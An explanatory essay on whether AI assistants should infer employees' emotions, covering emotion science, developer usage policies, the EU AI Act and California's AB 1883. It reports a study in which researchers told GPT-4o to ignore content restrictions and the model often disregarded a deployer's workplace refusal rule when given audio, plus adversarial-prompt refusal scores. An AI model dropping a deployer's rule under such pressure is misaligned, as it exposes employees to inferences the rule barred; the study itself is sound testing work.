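# Should AI assistants refuse to infer employees' emotions when the science is contested?

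## What it means to infer an employee's emotions

Emotion inference means concluding what a person feels from outward evidence, such as their face, voice, writing or other behaviour. People do this routinely, and technology companies have offered automated versions since at least the 2010s. Employers can now do it more simply by asking an AI assistant, meaning a general-purpose AI model that answers requests in conversation or inside another product. A manager can paste in a colleague's messages, or upload a picture from a video call, and ask what the colleague is feeling. People disagree about whether the assistant should answer, and those who want it to refuse disagree about why. Much of the argument depends on distinctions that people often blur in everyday speech.

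### Expressions, feelings and lasting conditions

An onlooker can observe an expression, such as a scowl, a raised voice or a curt sentence, but can't directly observe the feeling behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) divides a hiker's fear of a grizzly bear into parts: the hiker judges the bear dangerous, her heart speeds up, she has an unpleasant feeling, her jaw drops, she wants to run, and her attention narrows to the bear. These parts occur together in a typical episode, but some can occur without the others. Rust (2026), in *Emotions, Moods, and Affective States*, points out that some disorders make people laugh or cry without feeling happy or sad, and that a smile may be a social signal rather than a sign of pleasure. For example, an employee may smile through a difficult client meeting.

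An emotion, as the term is usually used, is a response to something in particular and passes fairly soon, while a mood lasts longer and often has no obvious trigger. Rust recalls that the 1980 edition of American psychiatry's diagnostic manual compared emotions to weather and moods to climate. Researchers have never fully agreed on where to draw the line, and one of the American Psychological Association's two definitions of "mood" describes a short-lived state. But the rough distinction is good enough to tell when a question mixes the two.

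Burnout is even further from a passing emotion. The World Health Organization's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) defines it as a syndrome that results from chronic workplace stress and has three dimensions: exhaustion, mental distance from the job or cynicism about it, and reduced effectiveness at work. The organisation does not class it as a medical condition. An irritable message could come from someone who meets that description or from someone who likes the job and slept badly. Reduced effectiveness concerns a person's work, and the tone of their messages may not reflect it at all.

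In written text, there is also a gap between the tone of the words and how the author feels. Sentiment analysis classifies the tone of a text as positive, negative or neutral, and concluding from this that the author is unhappy takes a further inference. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 social media users to label the emotions in their own posts. Many labelled a post "neutral" although its wording contained recognisable emotional cues. Others reported feelings that the words hardly showed. One person introduced a pet dove in a couple of flat sentences and a smiley, and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Tone in office writing can also reflect habit, since some people are curt with everybody.

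### Two yardsticks

Checking an inference about someone's emotions requires comparing it with either a self-report or an observer label. A self-report is the person's own statement of what they feel or felt. An observer label is the emotion that another person, or a model, assigns to the person's face or words.

Self-report has the better claim to measure what someone feels. As Rust explains, there is no agreed external ground truth for emotions. Researchers rely on self-report more than on any other measure. *Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli* recommends it for feelings but prefers physiological measures for bodily arousal, which people can misjudge. Asking people how they feel may also change the emotion. In *The Effects of Measuring Emotion*, Kassam and Mendes (2013) gave volunteers a hard maths task meant to provoke anger or shame, and had half of them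 report their feelings during it. In the anger condition, the volunteers who reported their feelings had a different pattern of cardiovascular response from those who did not, but in the shame condition reporting made no significant difference. At work, an employee whose manager asks how she feels may also have good reason not to be fully honest.

Observer labels are easier to collect, because anyone can label a recording later without tracing the speaker. Most large collections of emotional speech contain only observer labels. But observers can agree with one another and still be wrong about the person. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) cites earlier work in which observers matched each other better than they matched the speaker. It also compares observers' ratings with speakers' own in one set of recordings, where people delivered monologues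 and rated their feelings straight afterwards. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, agreement was about −0.04 for how calm or excited the speakers were and 0.30 for how pleasant or unpleasant they felt.

A second set, of acted conversations, gave much higher figures, 0.56 and 0.78. There the speakers had rated themselves after watching their own recordings, and El-Tawil and colleagues think this timing probably explains the difference. It may: a person watching herself on video has become, in part, one more observer. (The acting could also have helped, since actors mean their feelings to show.)

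Observers can agree about an employee's emotion and still be wrong, because they see the same cues and largely share the same conventions about what those cues mean. If everyone on a team believes that a scowl means anger, they will all call a scowling colleague angry even when she is only concentrating. Adding observers makes the label more consistent, but it adds no information about her state beyond what her face already showed. Observers can also miss an emotion that is present. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), which compares writers' own reports with outside readers' labels for customer-service messages, includes cases where the writer reported annoyance and outside readers saw a neutral message.

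The five models that Li and colleagues tested generally agreed with one another more than the human readers did, but their agreement with the writers' own labels was only poor to fair. So a claim that a system reads emotion with 90% accuracy means little unless we know whose labels it was scored against.

### Four tests for a scowl

Concluding from a scowl that someone is angry means reasoning backwards from an effect to its supposed cause. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) call this a reverse inference and set four conditions for it in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of research on facial expressions.

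- **Reliability** is how often the expression appears when the emotion is present: angry people scowl most of the time.
- **Specificity** is how far the expression appears only with that emotion: people who are confused, tired or concentrating seldom scowl.
- **Generalisability** is whether the pattern holds for other people and settings: scowls go with anger in a Lagos office as they do in a Boston laboratory.
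- **Validity** is whether a measure captures what it is said to measure: evidence other than the scowl confirms that the scowling person is angry.

Barrett and colleagues advise calling a facial movement a scowl, rather than an expression of anger, unless it strongly meets all four criteria. They add that studies of faces almost never address validity.

Reliability and specificity are easy to confuse, but a hypothetical example shows the difference. Suppose an employee is angry in 50 of 1,000 moments at work. She scowls in 60% of the angry moments, which makes 30 scowls. She also scowls in 10% of the other 950 moments, perhaps at a spreadsheet or because of light from a window, which makes 95 more. Only 30 of her 125 scowls come with anger, so an onlooker who reads anger into every scowl is right 24% of the time. If reliability rose to 90%, so that she scowled in 45 of the angry moments,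 the onlooker would still be right only about a third of the time. Greater specificity would help more. If she scowled in 60% of the angry moments but only 2% of the others, 30 of her 49 scowls would come with anger, and the onlooker would be right about 61% of the time. An employer usually doesn't know either rate for a given employee, or how often she is angry.

Experiments can show how far real faces, voices and messages pass these tests. According to the review, people scowl in anger more often than chance would predict, but not reliably enough to diagnose anger from a scowl.

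### What a general assistant changes

Developers of purpose-built emotion software gather labelled faces or recordings, train a model for that single task and sell it to a known customer. A general assistant needs no such preparation. *Multimodal Emotion Recognition with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in the field from small task-specific models to large general ones. *OmniVox* (Murzaku and Rambow, 2025) tested four general models that accept sound as well as text. Without training for the task, they matched or beat specially trained audio models on two standard emotion benchmarks. On a video benchmark covered in *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (2025), however, untuned general models trailed the specialised ones.

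A manager with a phone could use an AI model to label the emotions in a post in a minute. Li and colleagues did this with off-the-shelf models from 2023 and 2024. They gave the models a list of 27 emotions with definitions, along with screenshots of posts, more than half of which combined pictures with text. The models then returned emotion labels.

The other difference is that an assistant often has less information about the context than a vendor of emotion software, which knows who its customer is and how the customer will use the product. An assistant often receives a block of pasted text and a question, which may not show whether the person typing is a manager, a worried friend, or the employee herself writing in the third person to see how she sounds. The deployer (the organisation that puts an AI system to use, here usually the employer) may or may not add instructions that describe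 the setting. The assistant also usually has no information about what happens to its answer, which could lead to a kind word or end up in a personnel file.

### Five requests

Requests of this sort vary a good deal. Five invented but ordinary ones mark out the range.

1. A manager pastes a named employee's chat messages and asks whether she is angry or burnt out.
2. A human resources (HR) team wants a weekly emotion score for each employee, drawn from email and chat.
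3. A manager uploads stills from a video call and asks who is bored or hostile.
4. HR pastes 400 anonymous survey comments and asks for the overall mood.
5. An employee asks how her own draft, or her boss's message, comes across.

Request 1 is for a choice between anger and burnout, but the employee could have both or neither, because anger is an episode and burnout is a chronic syndrome. The messages also bear on each differently. Request 2 is for a single number, but it doesn't specify whether that number would measure the tone of the week's writing, a series of separate emotions, or a mood. It also includes no way to check the score, which could be produced every Friday for years without anyone asking the employees whether it was right.

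The words in request 3 are a problem even before anyone looks at a face. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives boredom as a borderline case, which ordinary speakers are split on calling an emotion, and hostility as a disposition, meaning a standing tendency rather than a passing event. A still image records a fraction of a second, so it might show a yawn but can hardly show a standing tendency.

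Request 4 looks the most like ordinary sentiment analysis. An assistant can report that most of the comments about scheduling are negative without judging what any one person feels, and anyone can check that report against the comments. "Mood" here loosely means the general tone of what people chose to write, and it leaves out anyone who skipped the survey.

Request 5 calls for a different standard. An employee who asks how her draft comes across wants to know how readers will take it, so the right answer is the readers' impression, even if it misses what she felt while writing. Agreement among observers helps answer her question, though it proves little about feelings. The same standard applies if she asks how her boss's message reads. If she then asks whether he is angry with her, she is asking the assistant to infer his emotions from evidence no better than the manager has in request 1.

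An assistant might refuse some or all of these requests because the law forbids the inference, as European Union law does for some workplace uses of biometric data (personal data drawn from the body or bodily behaviour, such as a face, a voice or a typing rhythm). It might refuse to protect privacy, because employees should be able to decide whether to disclose their feelings, however accurate the inference is. Or it might refuse because the science is so weak that any answer would present a guess as a finding. Alternatively, it could answer and state the limits. If the evidence supports only part of what was requested, it could give that part and explain why it is withholding the rest.

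## What AI developers' rules say, and how their models respond

AI developers already have written rules on emotion inference, mostly in usage policies, which bind the customer. Anthropic, for instance, can warn customers who break its *Usage Policy*, limit their use or end their access. But a usage policy doesn't determine how the model responds when a manager types in a question. Developers shape that through training, and some publish separate documents describing the behaviour they want. So an assistant may answer a question that the usage policy prohibits, or refuse one that it allows.

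### What customers may not do

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, forbids customers to "build or support" emotion recognition systems or techniques that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The rule applies in any setting and names no type of data, so it covers text as well as faces. It appears in the policy's section on surveillance, which has two relevant exemptions. Customers may analyse or track people who have agreed to it, and they may carry out aggregated or anonymised analysis if they don't use it for a purpose the section prohibits.

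*Anthropic API usage policy*, a page on the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, gives 12 November 2026 as the policy's effective date. Anthropic's earlier *Usage Policy* (2024) was stricter. It had no medical or safety exception, and it separately barred customers from tracking a person's emotional state without consent. The current tracking clause lists biometrics, movements and communications but not emotional state. The new emotion rule's wording resembles the ban in the European Union's AI Act, though that ban covers only workplaces and education.

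OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, bar customers from inferring an individual's emotions at work or in education, unless this is necessary for medical or safety reasons. An earlier copy of the policies has the same wording, so the November update did not change the rule. The rule appears under the heading "Respect privacy" and has no exemption for people who consent, although OpenAI can approve exceptions for particular partners. An OpenAI help page, *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements*, lists the same practice among those that Article 5 of the Act prohibits. The usage policy has no geographical limit, so it also applies to employers outside the EU.

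Microsoft sells businesses access to AI models, including OpenAI's, under an *Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct*. Version 2.0, from April 2025, forbids customers from inferring emotional states from "physical, physiological, or behavioral characteristics", such as facial expressions or speech patterns. The ban applies in any setting, with no medical or safety exception. Another clause restricts the inference of sensitive attributes but allows customers to detect the position of a person's mouth, such as a smile or a frown. Customers may therefore record an expression but not infer the feeling behind it.

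In December 2024, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* had no rule that mentioned emotions. Its closest clauses barred customers from monitoring people without their consent, and from automating decisions without human supervision in fields such as employment when those decisions seriously harm individual rights.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Any | Workplaces and education | Any |
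| Type of data | Any | Any | Physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics |
| Exceptions | Medical or safety reasons; analysis people have agreed to; aggregated or anonymised analysis | Medical or safety necessity; partners approved case by case | None in the clause |
| Stated ground | Surveillance (section heading) | Privacy (section heading); EU law (help page) | None in the clause; the code as a whole aims to fit laws such as the AI Act |

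Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives weak validity as a reason for its rule. The exceptions also fit a concern for privacy better than doubts about accuracy. Neither a medical purpose nor an employee's consent makes a system more accurate, but both can affect whether the analysis wrongs her. A developer worried mainly about accuracy might instead exempt systems shown to work, but neither policy does. The safety exception is at least compatible with a concern about accuracy, because weak evidence may be worth acting on when a false alarm would do little harm and a missed emergency could kill someone.

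Both companies also have rules about employment decisions. Anthropic's apply to anyone who uses Claude for a recommendation on hiring, promotion or pay, or to evaluate a worker's performance or behaviour. A qualified person must review the recommendation and have the authority to change it, and the employer must tell the worker that AI helped produce it. Anthropic's earlier *Usage policy update* described these requirements as covering consumer-facing uses, which would have excluded many internal HR tools. OpenAI requires human review before customers automate high-stakes actions in employment.

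Meeting these requirements doesn't lift the ban on emotion inference. Anthropic also exempts internal analysis that isn't itself the final recommendation. A manager who privately asks what a colleague feels may therefore be outside the employment rules, even if the answer influences a performance review she writes months later.

### Weak evidence as a reason

In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the features of Azure Face, its face-analysis service, that were meant to infer emotional states, and it gave scientific reasons for doing so (Microsoft, 2022). It said that experts inside and outside the company had pointed to a lack of scientific consensus on the definition of "emotions", and to problems in generalising the inferences across uses, regions and demographic groups. It also cited heightened privacy concerns. Generalisability is one of the four tests that Barrett and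 colleagues set for facial expressions. Definition is a separate problem, because even if a system matched people's self-reports perfectly, it would still be unclear what those reports measure.

Microsoft withdrew the features from new customers at once and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using them, according to its companion post, *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. It kept the technology for controlled accessibility uses, including Seeing AI, its app for people with disabilities. The post also warned that customers could use such features to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services. This helps to explain the exception for accessibility, because someone using an app for blind people is less likely to be deciding another person's pay, even though the inference is no more accurate there.

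*Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"*, by Emotional AI, a research group that studies emotion technology, points out that Microsoft retired emotion inference only in Azure Face. For other systems that claim to infer emotions, Microsoft promised only careful analysis, which the group considered much weaker. Microsoft's 2025 code of conduct is broader, covering speech as well as faces and applying across the company's AI services.

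OpenAI also has a category based on the strength of the evidence, but it appears in the system cards that describe the testing of its models, not in the rule about emotions. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), for an early model that could interpret images, defines an "ungrounded inference" as one that the information provided doesn't justify. Its examples are questions about a photograph, such as which person is more dangerous or what job a woman has. OpenAI trained the model to refuse such questions about people. It called this a conservative approach and hoped that later models might answer questions about people in low-risk contexts.

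OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) classes an inference about a speaker as ungrounded if it can't be made from the audio alone, such as one about intelligence, personality or religion. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for these inferences. For traits that a listener could plausibly hear, such as an accent, it trained the model to give a hedged answer, for example that the speaker sounds British. The share of correct responses across both kinds of question rose from 60% in an early version of the model to 84% in the released one.

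Emotions aren't on the list of ungrounded inferences, and it isn't obvious how to classify them. Judging whether a caller sounds angry is much like identifying her accent, because a listener can hear a raised voice. Judging whether she is angry is closer to judging her personality, because the recording may not provide enough evidence. Under the system card's logic, an assistant could describe how she sounds but decline to say what she feels. If she is at work, OpenAI's usage policy bars inferring her emotions even when the evidence is good.

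### How models respond

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document meant to guide the model itself. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the Spec's foundation as faithfulness to human intent, within firm boundaries, and lists honesty and minimising harm among its other values. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence should match how often it is right. Anthropic also lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the things Claude should weigh.

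These values support different responses to a manager who asks about an employee's emotions. Honesty and calibration are reasons not to say flatly that the employee is angry, but they allow a hedged answer. Privacy is a reason not to give even an accurate answer. Faithfulness to the user's intent is a reason to help the manager, because the manager is the user and the employee isn't part of the conversation. Such general values leave much to the model's judgment, so researchers have to test assistants to find out what they do.

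In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) reported how well the models refused to make ungrounded inferences from images. On ordinary prompts, o3 scored 0.99 and o4-mini scored 0.95. On adversarial prompts, which try to get around a model's safeguards, they scored 0.92 and 0.81. So the models could refuse a whole class of questions about people fairly consistently. The card's examples are the same two as in 2023, about who is dangerous and what job someone has. OpenAI doesn't break the scores down by topic, so a model could do well on this test and still tell a manager who looks bored.

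He, Qi and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models*. They gave GPT-4o 174 clips in which eight actors spoke emotionally neutral sentences in a happy or an angry voice. In standing instructions, they told the model to label each speaker as happy or angry, guessing if unsure, but to return a refusal code if anyone asked it to infer emotions in a workplace or a school. The user's message then described the clip as a client's conversation with a paralegal and told the model to ignore any restrictions on content.

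GPT-4o refused on 43.1% of the clips. When He and colleagues gave it only a transcript, it refused every time. They conclude that the model recognised the workplace setting from the text, and that the sound of the voice led it to disregard the instruction to refuse. Another possible explanation is that the neutral sentences contained no clues to emotion, which made refusing easier when the model had only the words.

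When the model did answer, it correctly labelled 84.6% of the happy clips but only 48.3% of the angry ones, about the same as guessing between the two options. An answer counted as correct if it matched the emotion the actor was playing, so even the higher figure is little evidence of how well the model would identify an employee's feelings.

The test also differs from an ordinary manager's question. The researchers pressed the model hard to answer, and they supplied the rule against workplace inference themselves, so the refusals show how well GPT-4o followed that rule, not what it would have done without one. The speaker was a law firm's client, and it is debatable whether a rule about emotions in the workplace protects clients as well as staff. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the assistants of late 2026 may behave quite differently. But the result shows that a model can refuse a written request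 and grant much the same request when it comes with a recording, so a text-only test could make an assistant look more careful than it is.

### The five requests under these rules

The weekly emotion score in request 2 is the clearest violation, because Anthropic forbids systems that infer named people's emotions and OpenAI forbids inferring emotions at work. Neither policy would allow it even if a person checked each score. HR might argue that employees had agreed to the analysis, which Anthropic would exempt, but the policy doesn't specify whether a clause in an employment contract counts as agreement, or whether an employee must be able to refuse without losing her job. HR might also call the number a measure of tone. That would better describe what the software can observe, but managers could easily read a score attached to an employee's name as a measure of how she feels.

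The video stills in request 3 fall under all three companies' rules, and Microsoft's fits them most closely. Its clause covers any term that people commonly use for an emotional state, so it probably applies to boredom and hostility even if they aren't strictly emotions. An assistant could still report that one person is yawning and another is frowning.

Request 1, about whether a colleague is angry or burnt out, is harder. OpenAI's rule covers the question about anger, because it applies to any inference about an individual's emotions at work. It is less clear whether Anthropic's rule applies, because a manager who pastes in a few messages once isn't obviously building or supporting a system, though "techniques" could be read broadly enough to include what the manager is doing. Microsoft's rule applies only if typed words count as a behavioural characteristic, and its examples are all of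 faces and speech.

Burnout adds doubt because it isn't an emotion. A manager might also say she is asking for medical reasons, although the World Health Organization doesn't class burnout as a medical condition. OpenAI requires the inference to be necessary, which is hard to show if the manager could ask her colleague how she is doing. If the manager asks Claude to assess burnout, Anthropic's separate rules on evaluating workers or assessing mental health could also apply.

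The policies are most permissive about request 4, on the mood of 400 anonymous comments. OpenAI's rule concerns an individual's emotions, and Anthropic exempts anonymised and aggregated analysis. But removing names may not make the comments anonymous. If one mentions being the only person on the night shift, colleagues will know who wrote it, and a follow-up question about how that person feels would be the same as request 1.

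Request 5 mostly falls outside the rules, since an assistant can judge how a draft comes across without inferring what its author feels. It becomes harder if the employee asks whether her boss's message means he is angry with her. OpenAI's rule depends on the setting, not on who is asking, so read literally it forbids her question just as it forbids her boss's question about her. It also has no exemption for consent, so it would forbid her to ask what her own messages reveal about her feelings, even though only her privacy would be at stake.

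## The case for refusing because the law forbids it

Under the argument from law, an assistant should refuse to judge an employee's emotions when the law forbids it and help otherwise, whatever its developer thinks of the science. The reason given is that a private company has no standing to settle a scientific dispute for all its users, as it in effect does when its assistant refuses because the science is weak. Legislators debate laws in public and answer to voters, and an employer who thinks officials have misapplied a law can go to court. A manager whose assistant refuses her question can only rephrase it or try another product.

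California's new law, Assembly Bill 1883, shows that a legislature can scrutinise a rule far more than a developer writing a refusal rule has to. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), a page that collects the bill's versions, votes and official analyses, records votes in six committees and six rounds of amendments between February and August. More than a hundred organisations took a side. The Senate then passed the bill by 28 votes to 9, and the Assembly approved the final version by 56 to 8.

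A law that binds an employer doesn't automatically bind the assistant it uses, so the argument needs another step. A human assistant in HR would be expected to decline a task that would make the employer break the law, and the same expectation could apply to an AI model. Which requests this would justify refusing depends on what the laws forbid.

### The European ban

Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), issued two days later, explain how the Commission interprets the ban. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act,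 mainly to postpone its rules for high-risk systems, but not to change this ban.

The ban covers both providers, who supply the system, and deployers, who use it. An employer whose HR staff use an assistant to infer emotions is a deployer, even if the developer never intended that use. It is less clear whether the ban covers the developer, because the Act bans putting a system into service only if it is "for this specific purpose", and a general assistant has many purposes. But a footnote in the guidelines suggests that a product on sale may fall under the ban if it is merely capable of inferring emotions. Taken literally, that would cover most assistants that accept pictures or sound, though companies sell them openly across the EU.

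The European Commission reads "emotions" broadly, so an employer can't avoid the ban by calling anger an "angry attitude". Pain and fatigue don't count, because the Act treats them as physical states, so an employer may use a system that warns a driver he is getting tired. Detecting an expression doesn't count either. Software may record that a person is smiling, for example to count how often a broadcaster's newsreaders smile at the camera, but concluding that the person is happy is emotion recognition.

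It is less clear whether the ban applies if an assistant reports only that two people in a video still are frowning, and the manager then concludes that both are angry. The guidelines exempt expressions unless they are used to infer emotions, and a court would have to decide whether the manager's own inference counts.

"Workplace" is also broad. It includes home offices, cars and virtual spaces, and the ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees, but not customers. A call centre may use voice analysis to detect an angry caller, for instance to help staff cope, but may not use it to track its own employees' anger. The guidelines allow emotion recognition for an employee's personal training, as long as HR never sees the results and they have no effect on her job. Systems that monitor a team's emotional tone from the voices and images in hybrid meetings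 fall under the ban, even if the purpose is to prevent conflict. That example, also from the guidelines, is close to request 3, about who looks bored or hostile on a video call.

The medical and safety exceptions are narrow. The medical exception covers therapeutic uses of certified medical devices, and help for employees who are autistic, blind or deaf. It doesn't cover general wellbeing, and the European Commission rules out systems intended to detect burnout or depression at work. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so preventing theft doesn't qualify. An employer may measure boredom if a lapse of attention would be dangerous, for example around hazardous chemicals, but must show that the measure is strictly necessary and that nothing less intrusive would work. The employer may not reuse the data to assess the employee's performance.

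Under Article 99 of the Act, an organisation that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

### Typing rhythm but not words

Article 5(1)(f) refers to AI systems that infer emotions, without mentioning biometric data. But the Act elsewhere defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that relies on biometric data, and the European Commission applies that definition to the ban so that the Act's rules on emotion have a similar scope. For an assistant that mostly handles text, this choice matters more than any other.

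Biometric data here includes faces, voices, posture, gait, heartbeat and typing rhythm, but not the content of a message. An employer would therefore break the ban by inferring irritation from how an employee types, but not from what she types. The guidelines' example of permitted text analysis is only a system that identifies the tone of an article. But they also exclude from the ban all systems that infer emotions without biometric data, which would include a system that reads an employee's chat messages.

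The limit comes from non-binding guidelines, and the article's wording is broad enough to cover text, so the Court of Justice could reject the limit. A developer that relies on the guidelines is making a reasonable guess about how the court would rule. Member states may also pass laws that protect workers more strongly.

### Inferred emotions as personal data

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to text. It covers any information relating to an identifiable person, including other people's opinions of her. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, an assistant's remark that a named employee seems resentful is her personal data, whether or not it is true.

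The employer therefore needs a lawful ground for generating the remark, must generally inform the employee, and must usually give her a copy if she asks. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate. An employer could perhaps meet that requirement by recording the remark as a guess, but not by entering "resentful" in her file as a fact. The regulation's list of specially protected data includes health but not emotions, so an inference about burnout or depression may face stricter rules than one about anger.

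The GDPR defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act does. As the European Commission notes, the GDPR counts data as biometric only if they allow or confirm a person's unique identification, so a system that analyses a face for emotion without identifying anyone may fall outside that definition.

California's Consumer Privacy Act is a weaker counterpart that has covered employees since January 2023. According to a state Senate analysis in CalMatters' record, the act applies to inferences about a worker's characteristics and gives workers the right to see, correct and delete their data. But it covers only for-profit companies above certain thresholds, such as $25 million in annual revenue.

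Both laws impose duties on the employer but don't flatly prohibit the inference. An assistant usually can't tell whether the employer has met those duties. Data protection law is therefore a reason for the assistant to warn a manager about them, but a poor basis for always refusing.

### California's AB 1883

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026 with three other laws on AI at work, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), bars employers from using an AI-based "workplace surveillance tool" on employees to recognise, infer or predict an individual's emotional state. It also bans the collection of neural data, meaning measurements of nervous system activity. The law applies to public and private employers but places no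 duty on AI developers.

A surveillance tool is any system that collects, or helps collect, employees' "data, activities, communications, actions, biometrics, or behaviors" other than through direct observation by a person. The definition seems to include written messages, because it lists communications separately from biometrics.

The bill's history supports the same reading. In March, the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *Workplace surveillance tools* (2026) described a version that defined emotion recognition as the analysis of biometric data and physical state, such as facial expressions, tone of voice and heart rate. That definition would have put California close to the European position, but legislators removed it in April. A Senate analysis in CalMatters' record lists systems that scan email among common surveillance tools, and local governments complained that the term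 would cover Microsoft Teams and Slack. However, the examples of emotion recognition that the bill's author gave legislators remained biometric, so an employer could argue that nobody intended the bill to cover a manager's reading of chat messages.

It is harder to say whether a single pasted thread counts. In request 1, the chat platform collected the messages, the manager read them in the ordinary way, and the assistant only interprets what she pasted. The definition's examples, which include video surveillance, geolocation and continuous time-tracking, also suggest monitoring that goes on for some time. But the definition begins broadly, with "any system, application, instrument, or device", and an assistant that stores the pasted messages collects them in some sense. The law would fit better if the assistant were built into the chat platform, because the same product would collect and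 interpret the messages. Courts haven't ruled on this because the law isn't yet in force.

Until a late amendment on 21 August, the bill banned AI surveillance tools that were *capable* of inferring emotions, which could have stopped employers from connecting almost any modern assistant to staff email. The enacted law instead bans using a tool *to* infer emotions. An employer may therefore have an assistant summarise staff messages, provided that nobody uses it to find out how staff feel.

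California's law "does not prohibit" employers from using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. The trade publication HR Dive reads this as permission to use such tools for safety. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) takes it to permit only tools that already fall outside the ban, which would make the clause nearly redundant. An earlier version expressly excluded AI that infers emotions from the safety exception, but legislators deleted that condition in July. The deletion favours the more permissive reading, though the clause is badly drafted and a court could adopt either one. Unlike the EU, California has no medical exception.

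Employers may also use a surveillance tool if they reasonably need it to comply with federal law or a binding federal contract on aircraft development, national security, defence or space. The law protects only employees, because legislators removed independent contractors from it in August.

**Penalties.** An employer may have to pay up to $500 for each violation. Barnes & Thornburg point out that the total could grow quickly if officials count violations per employee, per use or per incident. Suppose an employer gives 200 employees a weekly emotion score for a year. The maximum is $5.2 million if each score counts as a violation, or $100,000 if violations are counted per employee. The state Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can enforce the law and ask a court for an injunction and punitive damages. Legislators deleted a clause that would have let workers sue for damages themselves.

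### What unions and employers argued

The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, told legislators that emotion data could be unreliable and biased, for example when software misses cultural differences in expression and labels some people's speech "aggressive". It also called the monitoring itself an invasion of workers' physical, mental and emotional space. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Workplace surveillance tools* (2026) quotes the campaign group Oakland Privacy, which based its argument more purely on privacy, saying that how we feel on a given day is part of "what privacy is made of".

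Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, said they appreciated the bill's intent but opposed a blanket ban. They wanted to keep tools that detect unsafe driving, shouting, calls for help or inappropriate behaviour towards customers. They thought the law should restrict how employers act on the results, for instance when disciplining staff. Public employers feared losing routine security tools, and the County of Fresno warned that the bill would impede its response to threats of workplace violence.

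Some of these examples don't require emotion inference. Software can detect shouting from its volume and dangerous driving from the movement of the car. A tool that flags rudeness to a customer is a less clear case, because "rude" can describe either the words or the attitude behind them. Legislators gave employers much of what they wanted on other matters, dropping the proposed limits on facial recognition and on analysing how people walk, but they kept the ban on inferring emotions through every round of amendments.

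### The five requests under the two laws

| Request | EU ban, as the European Commission reads it | California's AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is this employee angry or burnt out, judging by her messages? | Does not apply: the evidence is text | May apply, but a single pasted thread is doubtful |
| 2. Weekly emotion score from email and chat | Does not apply, unless the score also uses typing rhythm or voice | Applies |
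| 3. Who looks bored or hostile in these video stills? | Applies | Probably applies, with some doubt about one-off use |
| 4. Overall mood of 400 anonymous comments | Does not apply | Probably does not apply: the question is not about an individual |
| 5. How does my draft, or my boss's message, come across? | Does not apply: the evidence is text | Does not apply: the person asking is not the employer |

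The two laws differ most on request 2. California's law fits it almost exactly, since the software would continuously collect communications and use them to infer each person's emotional state. The EU ban would not cover the same score, although the GDPR would still apply and the employer would need to justify scoring everyone every week.

Request 1 is more complicated in California because the law doesn't define "emotional state". Anger is clearly one, but an employer could argue that burnout isn't, because it is a chronic syndrome. This matters less in the EU, where the guidelines mention burnout by name and would forbid a system designed to detect it in an employee's voice.

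On request 5, both laws are more permissive than OpenAI's usage policy. California's law restricts only employers. The EU ban does not cover an employee who asks whether her boss is angry based on something he wrote to her. If he left a voice message, she would be asking about biometric data, and her position would be uncertain because the article bans emotion inference in the workplace without specifying who must be doing it. It would be odd if a law meant to correct an imbalance of power stopped the weaker party from asking.

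### Not knowing which law applies

To follow the law, an assistant must determine which law applies, and often it can't. A manager in Texas may supervise one person in Lyon and another in Sacramento, and paste in messages from both without mentioning where they work. Even if the assistant could detect the manager's location, that wouldn't reveal where the employees are.

The deployer can sometimes tell the assistant where employees work. For example, a company that installs an assistant for its HR department in France can put the location in the standing instructions. This doesn't help when a manager uses a personal account on her phone. The assistant could ask her where the employee works, or explain that the answer depends on it. She could lie, but a human adviser who believes a lie isn't usually to blame for believing it. Asking makes every such conversation longer, and the assistant would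 also have to keep up with the law in every country and state.

A developer could avoid the problem by applying the strictest law everywhere. OpenAI's policy, which has no geographical limit, works roughly like this. This rule is simple and hard to evade, but it gives up much of what made the argument from law attractive, because managers in Lagos can't vote for or against legislators in Brussels or Sacramento.

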